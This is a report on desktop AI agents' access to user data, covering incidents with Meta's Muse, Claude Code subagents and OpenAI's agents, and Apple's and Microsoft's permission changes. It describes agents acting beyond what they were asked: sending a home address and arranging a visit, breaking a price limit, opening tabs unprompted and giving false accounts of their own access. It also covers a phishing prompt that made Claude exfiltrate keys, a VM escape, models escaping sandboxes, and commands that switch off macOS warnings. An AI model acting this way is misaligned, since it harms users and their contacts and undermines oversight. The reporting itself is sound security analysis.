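Robb had supplied the address for pickups, so he could have foreseen that a buyer would get it. It is much harder to foresee that permission to send messages includes permission to make appointments. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sending an email or making a purchase, which could lead people to expect a similar check before it arranges a visit to their home.

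Robb's permission applied to anyone who replied to a listing, including people he had never dealt with. That is broader than the "Always allow" option in ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin, which applies to one existing conversation.

The statement that Robb was at home is a separate mistake, because even a correctly scoped permission would not have made it true. Muse had no way to verify where he was, as it wrote in a later message to him.

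This case has more outside evidence than the two deletions. EconoTimes reports that The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and that Meta examined its own records. Robb has also corrected his first account in a way that doesn't favour him. Before that correction, NDTV Profit cautioned that his screenshots did not explain why Muse had acted as it did. The permission now explains much of that.

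In a different error, involving another item, Muse apparently told someone that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged this mistake without further comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story. The breadth of the permission cannot explain this error, because the agent went against an instruction. Software could check a price limit before a message goes out, because the limit is only a number.

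Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his applications, and he says Meta plans to make the Marketplace prompt clearer. Withdrawing the permission stops further messages, but the buyer still knows where Robb lives. In this case that did no lasting harm. The two men cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer came back and bought something else.

The buyer had no say in the agent's access and saw no approval prompts. He drove half an hour for nothing, and he could not tell from the chat which messages a person had written. Robb has suggested marking automatic replies "Sent By Muse". The label would not have kept the address private, but it would have given the buyer reason to doubt that anyone was at home.

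### An email address in 150 web requests

Robb found out about the pickup the same night. Matt Waite, the founder of Excellent Software, says it took him about two weeks to notice, by chance, that agents on his Mac were giving out his email address.

According to *Excellent for Mac spots AI coding agent risks on Macs* (Lagonsin, 2026), Waite counted more than 150 web requests containing the address between 22 October and 6 November 2026, most of them to museums and image archives. He traced the requests to 58 commands from Claude Code's subagents, helper agents that take over parts of a task. The subagents were working in the background on jobs that included a brand study.

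One possible, harmless explanation is that the agent found Waite's address in his settings and supplied it as a contact address. Some online archives ask automated programs to include one so that the archive can get in touch if there are problems. It would be normal for a programmer to do this, but a programmer would know whose address it was and choose to share it.

Looking up pictures in a museum's archive seems only to read, but it also sends something out, as does opening the web page in Apple's example. A rule requiring approval before sending or deleting might therefore not have applied. Approving each command might not have given Waite a clear view of the requests either, because the 58 commands produced an average of more than two each.

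An instruction can also be lost without any compaction when the main agent hands work to a helper agent, or subagent. A subagent starts with its own context and does not inherit the history of the main conversation, according to PHP Architect's *Claude Code Subagents* (2026). If a user tells the main agent to keep an address private, the subagent receives that instruction only if the main agent passes it on. There is no sign that Waite had given such an instruction, so this design risk is not an established cause of what happened to him.

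Waite has a commercial interest in the story. His company sells Excellent for Mac, which searches agents' logs for this kind of event, and Lagonsin's article is about its launch. The basic app is free, and a version that monitors agents continuously costs $6 a month. His claim is nonetheless specific and fairly modest. He examined the session logs of three agent tools and counted a command only once when several logs repeated it. The museums' server records could in principle confirm the requests, but no outside check of his figures is public.

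An email address is among the least sensitive things an agent could disclose, and many people publish theirs. But the same kind of request could also carry a client's name or a line from a private note. The user might never find out, because a disclosure changes nothing on the computer, whereas someone is likely to notice a missing folder eventually. Disclosures are therefore probably less likely than deletions to appear in public reports.

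### Work that nobody asked for

In November 2026 Harveen Singh Chadha reported that OpenAI's dots had opened browser tabs on his Mac while it was locked. This is the least well documented of the five cases. Without logs or an explanation from OpenAI, outsiders cannot tell whether a dot was continuing an earlier task, using a permission Chadha had forgotten, or doing something OpenAI never intended.

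International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that ChatGPT Work can control tabs in Chrome once the user has installed an extension. With the right permissions, it can also act on websites where the user is signed in. The article describes ChatGPT, not dots, so it makes Chadha's account plausible but doesn't confirm it.

The account is harder to reconcile with Digital Trends' report that dots do read-only background research when they have no task. Opening a page changes very little, so it might count as reading, but a user who has agreed to background research may not expect it to happen in their own browser. This matters because the browser may be signed in to the user's accounts.

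Locking a Mac's screen keeps other people from using the computer, but programs that are already running can continue. If a dot had a working connection to the browser, the lock would not necessarily have interrupted it. Activity while the Mac was locked therefore does not by itself mean that an agent got around Apple's protections. A user who wants an agent to stop when they leave the desk has to close that connection or pause the agent.

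Robb's sale is a better documented example of unrequested work. After the buyer had left, Muse apologized to him from Robb's account, and only then told Robb about the dispute. The standing permission covered the apology, as it had covered the earlier messages, but Robb had asked for help selling a keyboard.

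## Can a user check what an agent was allowed to read?

After Muse mentioned one of his private conversations, Jason Aten, a technology columnist for *Inc.*, tried in September 2026 to find out how it had got the information. He and Meta gave conflicting accounts, and the available records were not enough to show which was correct.

### Aten's report and Meta's reply

Aten had installed Muse on his iPhone and on the Mac mini he uses to test agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. On 19 September he was discussing the new iPhones in Apple's Messages with Stephen Robles, his podcast co-host. Moments later, Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. It also mentioned a message from his editor about a column due on Monday. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without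 permission* quotes Aten as saying he never gave Muse permission to read his messages and remembers refusing it.

Aten asked Muse where its information came from. According to its reply, the Mac app had read incoming notifications and passed the information to the iPhone app, and Muse had no access to his chat history. Aten thought notification previews contained too little to account for the information Muse had. He then found that Muse's message syncing was on and had reached row 187,462 of his Messages database.

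That number does not mean that Muse uploaded 187,462 messages. A row number marks a position in the database, and a program that wants only new messages can note the latest row and start from there. Aten wrote that he was unsure how many messages the number represented. But a program normally has to open the database to learn its latest row, so if Aten interpreted the number correctly, Muse had read the database itself at least once.

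Meta replied on 30 September. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said the Messages connection was optional and could not read messages unless the user had turned on both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector. David Singleton said Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong. Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* points out that Meta did not admit to any unauthorised access.

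Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse did not appear in the Mac's list of applications for that permission. In a follow-up column, he wrote that he had declined to connect Messages but later found it enabled in Muse's settings. Heer thinks the column suggests that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off, though Aten does not say so explicitly.

These details are hard to reconcile. Apple says the list shows applications that have requested Full Disk Access. If Aten had turned the permission on and then off, Muse would normally still be listed with its switch off, unless he had removed it.

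### What the tests show about Aten's Mac

In Reece's test, macOS blocked his own application from accessing the Messages database, which supports Meta on one point. The documentation for macos-messages, a command-line tool for reading Messages, also attributes the error "Cannot read Messages database" to missing Full Disk Access.

Mac developer Jeff Johnson recorded the first launch of Muse on a fresh virtual Mac. Muse could open the right page of System Settings, but the user had to turn on Full Disk Access by hand. Johnson concluded that Aten must have granted it at some point, because otherwise Muse would have exploited an unknown flaw in macOS. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, thinks Aten probably forgot granting it or did not understand what he was turning on.

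Neither test can establish what settings Aten's Mac had in September. Reece tried two methods on his own machine, and Johnson used a new installation, perhaps of a later version of Muse. A flaw that neither of them knew about could also have given Muse access. Until March 2026, macOS had a flaw that let a program bypass these protections without Full Disk Access, as Mysk showed with Archive Utility. Reece is fairly confident that Muse does not read the database without permission, but he says it is "really hard to go back in time" and work out what went wrong.

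The evidence makes it likely that Full Disk Access was on for a while, but that alone would not show that Aten agreed to let Muse read his messages. He could have granted the permission so Muse could work with his files, and still have refused the Messages connector. If a fault in Muse then turned the connector on, both Aten's account of his refusal and Meta's account of macOS would be correct.

Heer notes that if Muse could still read Messages after Aten turned Full Disk Access off, macOS might have a security problem. A simpler possibility is that Muse copied messages to Meta's servers while the permission was on and used the copies later.

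Centrum.cz lists four possible explanations: a forgotten permission, a fault in the interface, a misreading of the sync data and a genuine bug. Nobody can tell which is correct without an independent forensic examination of the Mac or a successful reproduction of the incident.

### Reuters finds another way in

In November 2026, Reuters reported that Muse could read messages without using its connector. According to the version in The Straits Times, *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, the investigation followed up an internal post by a Meta employee. Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not recall giving it access to other apps.

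Reuters worked with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research organisation, to reproduce this. Testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device:

- On an Android phone, Muse took the text from push notifications.
- On a Mac, it used the accessibility permission together with screenshots.
- On an iPhone, the same request failed.

Muse had received the permissions it used when it was set up. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples Reuters had found "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other applications only through permissions users explicitly grant. The test results are compatible with that claim about permissions, but someone who has left a messaging connector off would hardly expect Muse to read the same messages from the screen.

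Stone may be right that the Messages connector needs two permissions, but the finding shows that Muse had other ways to see a conversation. If Aten had granted the accessibility and screen permissions, Muse could have learned about his chat with Robles without opening the database. This would not explain the row number, though. The testers had also asked Muse to read the messages, whereas the suggestion to Aten came unprompted.

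Apple told Reuters that using accessibility tools "for unintended purposes" could put personal information at risk, and a macOS update that week largely blocked this method.

### An agent's explanation is not a record

Muse's answer about notifications was plausible, and Reuters found that Muse could get messages that way on Android. On a Mac, apps can't freely read even notifications that have already appeared, because macOS protects the database that stores them, as a post on Michael Tsai's blog (2026) explains. So even if Muse's answer had been true, Muse would probably have needed some permission to read the notifications.

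A language model answers questions about its own access the way it answers other questions, by producing text that fits its context. If the agent software has not included a record of where a piece of information came from, the model has no record to base its answer on, but it may still give a specific and confident one.

This makes the answer unreliable whether it reassures or alarms the user. In another internal post that Reuters reviewed, a Meta employee reported that Muse had given him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never shared his bank details with it and feared that he was seeing someone else's. Meta said many such messages were hallucinations. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had revealed real data or made it up. A record of the data that the software gave the model could help settle that question, but asking Muse would not.

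Logs have helped in other cases. Waite used session logs to trace his email address to 58 commands, and Robb corrected his account of the Marketplace sale after going through the records with Meta. Software wrote those records as the events happened, so neither man had to rely on the model's later explanation.

### The records available to Mac users

The Mac's privacy settings show whether an application has Full Disk Access now, but not when the user granted it or what the application read. Tsai gives the example of an application that asks for Full Disk Access to read mail but then interferes with his Time Machine backups, which he would have no way of knowing.

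For some folders, as The Eclectic Light Company found, even the current settings can be misleading.

Other records exist only if the user has set up software to keep them beforehand. macOS 15.4 added permission events to Endpoint Security, Apple's interface for security software, according to *Posts Tagged “Transparency Consent and Control (TCC)”*, an index on Tsai's blog. Security software that was already logging these events could have recorded a change to Muse's access. SetShot, an application by the technology writer Adam Engst, takes snapshots of System Settings so users can see what has changed, according to *CCATP #844* (podfeet, 2026). SetShot itself needs Full Disk Access, so a user who tracks an agent's permissions this way has to give another program the same broad access, although Engst says SetShot only has to read data.

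According to Gear Live (2026), Meta says Muse also keeps an audit trail of its actions. The trail could contain details that macOS does not have, such as the task for which Muse read a message. But Meta's software produces the trail, so a fault that makes Muse read the wrong data might also leave the trail incomplete.

| Record | What it could show in a case like Aten's | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
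| Full Disk Access list in macOS | Whether Muse has the permission now | Earlier changes, and anything Muse read |
| Log of permission events | When the permission changed, if logging was already on | Anything Muse read |
| SetShot snapshots | A difference between two dates, if the snapshots cover this permission | A switch turned on and off in between, and anything Muse read |
| Muse's audit trail | Which actions Muse took, and possibly why | Anything Meta's software failed to record |

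To check an agent's account of what it read, a user needs a record that the agent cannot alter, so the operating system should keep it. A useful entry would give the time, the application, the file it opened and the permission it used. This would not have answered all of Aten's questions. Messages stores its conversations in one database, so a log of opened files could show that Muse had opened the database, but not that it had read the chat with Robles. The user would need Muse's own log for that, and could check it against the system's log for contradictions.

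### ChatGPT and the missing projects

Without such a record, users can also suspect a breach where there probably was none. In July 2026, a Reddit user complained that an update to ChatGPT's Mac app had disrupted his chats and projects. When he asked ChatGPT where the missing projects were, it gave him the exact location of a folder on his Mac. He concluded that the app was listing and indexing his files without permission, even though it did not have Full Disk Access (Sohail, 2026, *ChatGPT’s Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List*).

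Other Reddit users offered more ordinary explanations. One pointed out that any Mac application outside a sandbox can find the user's home folder, while certain folders such as Documents need separate permission. Another said the new app could run commands on the computer, including the one that lists a folder's files. Sohail reports no explanation from OpenAI, but he cites the app's risk statement. According to that statement, the app can read and edit files in its workspace and ask for further access when needed.

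The commenters had not examined the user's Mac, but their explanation fits the way macOS works and is enough to account for what he saw. An app that lists a folder once to answer a question can give the same answer as one that has indexed the whole disk, so the answer was not evidence of indexing.

His surprise is still understandable. He knew ChatGPT as a program for conversations, and after the update it could inspect his files. macOS would not have shown a dialog if the app looked only in unprotected folders. File names alone can be sensitive, for example if they name a client or an illness. A visible log of the commands ChatGPT had run would have let him check what it had looked at.

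### The people at the other end

Neither Robles nor the editor whose deadline Muse mentioned had any say in whether Muse could read their conversations with Aten. If Aten did refuse access, his refusal was meant to protect their messages as well as his own, and they would not have known if it failed.

*Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) quotes Apple's warning that communication apps with Full Disk Access can "compromise the privacy of the people users are communicating with". Fortune reports that the privacy company Proton made the same point about ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin.

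The problem is older than desktop agents. Heer points out that iCloud device backups include the user's Messages history by default, in a form Apple can decrypt. A user can turn on stronger encryption, but the other person in the conversation may not have.

An agent may also remember what it reads and use it later. Meta says Muse retains information it judges important, which can include facts about other people. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that its memory could cover a user's friends, family and contacts. Paul Walsh, in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* (2026), writes that Muse builds detailed profiles of relationships, including those with people who have never installed it, and updates them every hour. He also says internal instructions exposed by TIME show Muse analysing how to influence individuals.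 Such instructions are evidence of what Meta asked the model to do, but they don't show what Muse has stored about a particular person.

People who write to an agent's user have few ways to protect themselves. Signal's encryption did not keep the sister's message from Muse, and a log on the employee's phone would not have helped her, because only the phone's owner could see it.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants developers to be able to mark their applications as off-limits to agents, and operating systems to enforce the rule. This would protect both people in a Signal conversation, even if one of them had given an agent broad access. It is a less likely solution for email, since many users install an agent so that it can read their mail.

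## How did Apple and Microsoft change the rules of access?

Operating system makers can enforce limits on agents, as Whittaker wants them to do for Signal. Microsoft has changed its rules twice since 2024, both times after public criticism, and Apple began changing its own in November 2026. Each change gave users more control, but the smallest permission they can grant is often still much broader than the task requires.

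### Windows Recall becomes opt-in

Recall, which Microsoft announced in May 2024 for a new class of Windows laptops, is a search feature, not an agent. It takes screenshots every few seconds and stores the text that appears in them so that users can find something they saw weeks earlier. Microsoft originally planned to have it on by default.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that Recall kept this text in an ordinary database file. Disk encryption protected the file while the computer was off, but not once the user had logged in. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a program called TotalRecall that copied the text and screenshots. Malware on the same computer could have done the same.

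On 7 June 2024, Microsoft made Recall opt-in. It also encrypted the database and required users to confirm their identity with a face, fingerprint or PIN before searching it. A week later it postponed Recall's launch, and the feature did not reach ordinary users until April 2025.

The opt-in rule protects people who don't want Recall, while those who turn it on depend on its encryption. Neither measure protects other people whose messages appear on a Recall user's screen. In May 2025 Signal therefore began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default. It used a Windows feature meant for copy-protected films because Microsoft had not given developers a dedicated way to keep an app out of Recall.

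### Windows gives agents their own account

Windows rarely stops a classic program from opening the files of the person who started it, but it does enforce a boundary between user accounts. Microsoft used that boundary for Copilot Actions. According to Microsoft, the agent has its own account, and the user can share files with it as they would with another person who uses the same computer.

The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It can operate programs there while the user does something else, and it sees little of the user's own desktop. According to a Microsoft support article (2025), the workspace is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. Because Windows treats the agent much like a second person, a user who shuts down the computer during a task may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC".

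A separate account also makes it possible to tell the agent's actions from the user's. Microsoft wants agents to keep logs that Windows can check against a tamper-evident record. Aten lacked this kind of evidence in his dispute with Meta. But Microsoft states this as a principle for agents, which does not mean that users can open such a log yet.

The same article warns that injected instructions could lead an agent to install malware as well as send out data, and advises users to understand these risks before they turn the feature on. The separate account limits what the agent can reach if it follows such instructions, but does not help the model recognise them. The choice of folders therefore matters a great deal.

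### The six folders

In its October 2025 announcement, Microsoft promised that an agent would have access only to what the user explicitly permitted. It also said that during the preview Copilot Actions would have access to folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures, and would need authorisation only for data elsewhere. Both statements can be true only if turning on the experimental feature counts as explicit permission for everything in those folders.

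Windows Latest, a Windows news site, criticised this in November. It pointed out that Microsoft was giving agents access to personal files while admitting that the agents could misbehave, and that Microsoft's documentation implied the access was automatic. Many people keep most of their personal files in these folders, so a separate account that could open them all did little to protect those files.

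On 5 December 2025 Microsoft updated its support article to say that, in newer preview versions of Windows, an agent has to ask before it opens the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures or Videos folder. The user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. Windows Latest says Microsoft made the change after the site asked it for a statement.

The user cannot choose among the six folders. In the invoice task, an agent that needs a budget spreadsheet in Documents also gets permission to read and change the family photos in Pictures. "Ask every time" lets the user limit when the agent has this access, but each approval still covers all six folders.

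According to Windows Latest, the agent cannot open a folder locked to the user's own account unless it is one of the six. Users who want to protect private files therefore have to move them out of the folders where Windows programs normally save them. The agent can also open folders shared with every account on the computer, such as the public ones.

Similarly, the agent can use any application installed for all users, so keeping it out of an application requires installing that application only for particular accounts. Connectors have their own settings, including one for File Explorer and one for the system settings. Only an administrator can turn on the experimental feature, which then becomes active for everyone who uses the computer.

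The new rules apply only to agents that run in the agent workspace, not to those that run as classic programs under the user's own account.

The latest change listed in Microsoft's support article is dated 5 December 2025. At that point the feature was still an experimental preview, off by default, and Microsoft planned stricter rules for agent accounts. The article is therefore weak evidence of how Windows treats agents a year later.

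### Apple's warning of 2 October 2026

Up to macOS 27.2, an application needed Full Disk Access to read another program's stored data, and that permission covers almost everything on the Mac. Apple told developers in a post on 2 October 2026 that some of them were using it in ways that put users at risk without the users' "full knowledge and understanding". It promised controls that would require "very explicit user action", but gave no date or details.

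Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, explains why users might misjudge the permission. On an iPhone, no permission lets an application such as Muse read a user's email or encrypted messages, even if the user agrees to everything it asks for. Gruber argues that many people expect the same of a Mac, so they click "OK" each time and assume that Apple will stop anything truly dangerous.

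#### What prompted the change

Apple blamed "some developers" for the existing risk and wrote that the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. It did not name a company or an incident.

Gruber considers the post "clearly" a response to Muse and other agents. TechRadar's *Apple will start limiting Mac disk access for developers* calls the report about Muse and a user's messages the likely trigger. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* states that the incident "caught Apple's eye", although Engadget had noted in October that Apple cited neither Muse nor Meta.

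Their inference is plausible because Meta had publicly answered Aten's complaint two days before Apple's post, but several other agents were requesting the same permission. Gruber also suggested that confused Mac users may have been turning to Apple's support staff for help, and asked anyone working in an Apple shop whether this was true.

Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026) discusses Apple's announcement alongside disclosures that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. This connection is weaker because those models got into outside computers, mostly during security tests, whereas Apple was writing about permissions people give to applications on their own Macs.

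### The new screens in macOS 27.3

Apple released the first test version of macOS 27.3 on 3 November. A code researcher known as pdfu found two unfinished changes in it, according to IBTimes UK. One made Full Disk Access harder to turn on, and the other, called "Private Folders", let users give an application access to one folder at a time. Apple announced both kinds of control on 16 November with the second test version, beta 2.

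macOS 27.3 was still in testing at the start of December. Apple gave developers beta 3 on 30 November, as Appleosophy's *Apple rolls out the third developer beta of iOS 27.3, and more* (2026) reports. TuttoTech's *Sono disponibili le Beta 3 “per lo sviluppo” di iOS 27.3* (2026) expects the final version by the middle of December, judging by Apple's schedule the year before. Details could still change before then.

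Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes what a user has to do in beta 2 to give an application Full Disk Access:

1. The user opens the Full Disk Access list in System Settings, clicks the "+" button and finds the application on the disk.
2. macOS offers "Choose Folders" as the default button. A user who takes this option selects what the application may open, and the protections stay in place for everything else.
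3. To give full access instead, the user clicks "Bypass System Protections".
4. macOS lists the kinds of data the application could reach, each with its own red "OK" button. The user has to click every one of them before the "Turn On Full Disk Access" button works.
5. The user enters their password and clicks "Modify Settings".

The user sees a warning that "Your Mac will not be able to protect your data from" the application. According to Engadget, the items to confirm include reading, changing, deleting and exporting all data, and viewing hidden and recently deleted photos. Another item covers browsing history and acting as the user in the browser, which matters to anyone who stays logged in to their bank.

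The full route, from opening the list to clicking "Modify Settings", takes ten actions when there are three items to confirm. Before, the user usually only had to click a switch beside an application already in the list. Apple also removed the option of dragging an application into the list, which many developers had told their users to do.

Beta 3 restored some of the convenience. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that the "+" button now shows applications that have recently asked for the permission, although dragging still doesn't work. An agent can therefore appear as a suggestion again, but the user has to open the list first and still sees the warnings.

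Once an application has Full Disk Access, macOS permanently marks it with a red stop sign in the Files & Folders settings. The menu bar also lists all applications with the permission, according to Viticci (2026) in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*. Such a list might have helped Aten notice in time whether Muse had the permission, but it would not have shown what Muse read.

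#### Controlling other applications

Apple also divided Device Control and Data Access, the single switch that let an application operate the rest of the Mac. According to a 9to5Mac report that Hackett quotes, version 27.3 has two categories in its place:

- Accessibility is for assistive technologies such as screen readers. Their developers have to apply to Apple for an entitlement, a special authorisation built into the application.
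- System & App Protection Override is for other programs that control applications or automate tasks, which would include most desktop agents.

For the second category, users can choose which applications an agent may control, for example Mail but not Messages, or let it bypass the protections completely. Apple's support document, which Viticci quotes, says that an application with this full access can see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke.

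Users can also require an application to ask each time it needs access, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*. This works well for an occasional job like the invoice, but much less well for an agent that runs overnight, when nobody is there to answer.

An indicator appears in the menu bar while one application controls another through the new permission. Testers on Reddit complained that they could not dismiss it, and one found it "super annoying" with programs that arrange windows. The indicator is also less useful for safety if a harmless program triggers it all day, because the user is then less likely to notice when an agent triggers it.

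#### Who does not see the new screens

Permissions that users gave before the update stay in force. Apple's rule keeps backups and other programs that people rely on working, but someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September 2026 keeps that access without ever seeing the warnings. Apple was worried about these users in October, yet they would have to withdraw the permission and grant it again to go through the new screens.

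Developers of backup programs and assistive technologies can apply for entitlements that keep the old process for new installations. For now, applications that Apple already knows keep that process without an entitlement. Tsai finds it unclear whether the backup entitlement only skips the warnings or also allows functions that other applications will lose. Dave Nanian, who develops the backup program SuperDuper, reported that the program still worked in beta 2.

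Some testers found a way to avoid the screens. *macOS 27.3*, an article on the German site ifun, describes four Terminal commands that disabled the warnings, the per-app limits and the menu-bar indicator in beta 2. The published commands need an administrator's password, so an ordinary program could not run them unnoticed, but the maker of an agent could have included them in its setup instructions. TecnoAndroid reports that beta 3 removed some of these off switches.

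### Gruber and Viticci are reassured

In October, Gruber had worried that Apple would make Full Disk Access unusable for experienced users. He runs several applications that need it and did not want to approve them every time they did something. After seeing beta 2, he wrote that the changes gave users more control over their Macs and called the result "a very considered design".

Viticci, the editor of MacStories, had feared that Apple would abolish the permission. He now expects experienced users to click through the warnings, while everyone else gets a better explanation and a way to limit an agent to certain folders. He thinks this could help the agents' makers, because someone who would never give Meta or OpenAI access to the whole disk might give them access to one folder, provided the companies support the new settings.

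Both men are judging the design, and neither measured how ordinary users respond to it. There is some reason for optimism, because a Mac user will see the new screens only once or twice per application, and testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts. But the user sees the screens just when they want the agent to start working, and the agent's maker may have told them exactly which buttons to click. The default button probably matters more than the warnings, since a user who clicks it without much thought grants the narrower permission.

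Viticci also has some sympathy for criticism of Apple's motives. Apple shows these frightening warnings for competitors' agents but not for its own assistant, Siri AI, which has comparable access to the user's data and does not appear in the Full Disk Access list. TecnoAndroid reports that in macOS 27.3 Siri AI can carry out more complex actions in Messages and Calendar and manage files and folders.

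Siri differs from other companies' assistants because anyone who uses a Mac already has to trust Apple with the data on it. But that trust does not protect the user from a mistake by Siri's model or from instructions hidden in an email. A user comparing assistants in the privacy settings would also get the false impression that Siri has less access than the others.

### What developers say is missing

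Tsai, a Mac software developer, objects that an application cannot tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has chosen. An agent that needs the folder with the budget spreadsheet can only display instructions and rely on the user to follow them correctly. If it fails to find the file, it cannot easily determine whether it lacks permission or the spreadsheet is missing.

Apple advises users to contact the developer if they are unsure which folders to choose. For an agent, the developer is the company whose access the user is trying to limit. The company's simplest answer is to turn on everything, because that instruction works for every task.

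Another developer, Kevin Grant, doubts that applications will handle every combination of permissions, or that users will understand them. An application that uses six folders could face 64 combinations, and each additional folder doubles the number. He would prefer the application to propose the combination it needs, ideally only one, for the user to accept or refuse.

Tsai would also like a read-only option. He would share data more readily if he knew that an application couldn't damage it, and as a developer he doesn't want to frighten customers by asking for more access than he needs. Read-only access would stop an agent from deleting a folder of photos, but the agent could still send them to someone. Tsai worries less about this because he blocks most of his applications from the internet, which is hardly possible with an agent that depends on a cloud model.

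According to the ifun article, other developers want permissions that expire after a set time and a way to exclude particular folders from broad access. The second request is similar to the list of exceptions Alpert wants. These developers also point out that a program that searches for files by name may need only the files' locations, but has to ask for permission to read their contents.

More detailed choices are of limited value if the Mac does not record them correctly, and Tsai still hears from customers whose applications do not appear in the list after they have added them. A reset command sometimes helps. In the worst cases, the user has to turn off System Integrity Protection for the repair and then re-enter every permission for every application, or reinstall macOS.

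### The invoice under the new rules

The invoice task needs the mail program and a spreadsheet in the Documents folder. The table shows how closely a user could match the permission to the task.

| What the user might want | Windows preview, December 2025 | macOS 27.3, beta 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Documents but not Pictures | No, the six folders go together | Yes |
| Operate the mail program but not the messaging program | Only by changing which accounts each program is installed for | Yes |
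| Read files without being able to change them | No | No |
| Ask each time | Yes, for the six folders together | Yes |
| Apply the rules to any agent | No, only to agents in the agent workspace | Only to new requests, with exceptions for some applications |

The Mac's limits fit this task better, but they may be less suitable for an agent that should read only the user's messages. According to IBTimes UK, 9to5Mac cautioned before beta 2 came out that the folder permission might not cover where Messages keeps its database. If it doesn't, a developer whose agent needs to read the database directly still has to ask for access to the whole disk.

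Neither Apple's nor Microsoft's system has separate permissions for reading and sending mail, so the maker of an agent still decides whether the agent asks the user before replying to a supplier.

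## What protects the user when the prompt fails?

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. The prompt came ready to paste in an email that looked like an ordinary request for help. It included routine set-up steps, but also told Claude to read a file of access keys and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts.

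An approval prompt would probably not have helped, because the employee thought the request was genuine. Anthropic says its automatic screening had nothing unusual to detect, since the instruction came from the user. Limits on the agent's environment could have stopped the theft by keeping the key file out of reach or blocking the outgoing request. Such limits apply whatever the user approves. The exercise used a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often people fall for such emails.

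### A virtual machine or a separate computer

A virtual machine has its own operating system and files, so a command that runs inside it normally can't reach the rest of the computer. When Cowork runs locally, Claude's commands run in a virtual machine that contains the folder the user has connected and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's stored credentials stay outside it. If the user approves a command that deletes everything it can find, the rest of the disk is unharmed, but the command erases the connected folder, which is how Cowork could delete a family's photographs.

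Isolation has made Cowork less reliable and harder to connect to other software. At first Anthropic ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, and whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent software out and left only the commands and code inside. It also moved local connectors out, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic considers the loss of security from moving the agent software minimal, but a faulty or malicious connector now runs outside the virtual machine.

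The enclosure can also fail. In July 2026 the security company Accomplish AI reported that Claude could break out of Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac and reach files outside the shared folder. According to the company's account in Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*, Anthropic classified the report as "informative" and did not issue a specific patch. However, Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. Anthropic has also seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

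A separate computer gives stronger isolation, but the user has to buy and maintain it and copy over whatever the agent needs. Much of the benefit disappears if they sign in to their usual iCloud account, which can copy their documents and messages onto it. A separate computer also doesn't protect online accounts. Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails even though it ran on a Mac mini.

### One folder, and drafts without sending

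Narrow access reduces the damage an agent can do, even inside the folders the user chose. Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, read-write, or writable without deletion. For the invoice task, the budget spreadsheet's folder could be read-only and the notes folder writable without deletion.

Software that restricts an agent to a folder has to account for symbolic links, which are small files that point to other locations. Anthropic warns that the software must follow these links before it checks whether a path lies inside the permitted folder. Otherwise, a link could lead the agent out of the folder.

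In mail, the equivalent is an agent that can write drafts but not send them. Nothing leaves the mailbox even if the user clicks "Allow" out of habit or grants a standing permission. The user still has to read the draft, because clicking Send without reading it is no safer than approving a prompt out of habit.

The strength of this limit depends on the agent's credential for the mail account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. If the mail service can issue a credential that does not allow sending, a fault in the agent cannot bypass that restriction. Otherwise, the connector or the agent's settings enforce the limit. In Cowork, for example, a user can block the connector's tool for sending, but if the user has turned on computer use, Claude might still be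 able to click Send in the Mail program.

A user with 20 invoices has to open and send 20 drafts, which is as much work as answering 20 approval prompts. An agent that works overnight can prepare the replies but cannot send them.

### Limits on where data can go

A proxy is a program that forwards network requests and can refuse some of them. If all of the agent's traffic has to go through a proxy, the maker can restrict that traffic to approved addresses. Stolen files then cannot reach an attacker's own server, even if the user has approved the command to send them.

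In the Cowork theft, this limit failed because the attacker had an account with Anthropic's own services, whose address was approved. Anthropic says it has since added a proxy that checks for the user's session token and rejects requests with anyone else's key. Rehberger had proposed much the same restriction. Anthropic now treats approval of an address as permission for everything a program can do there.

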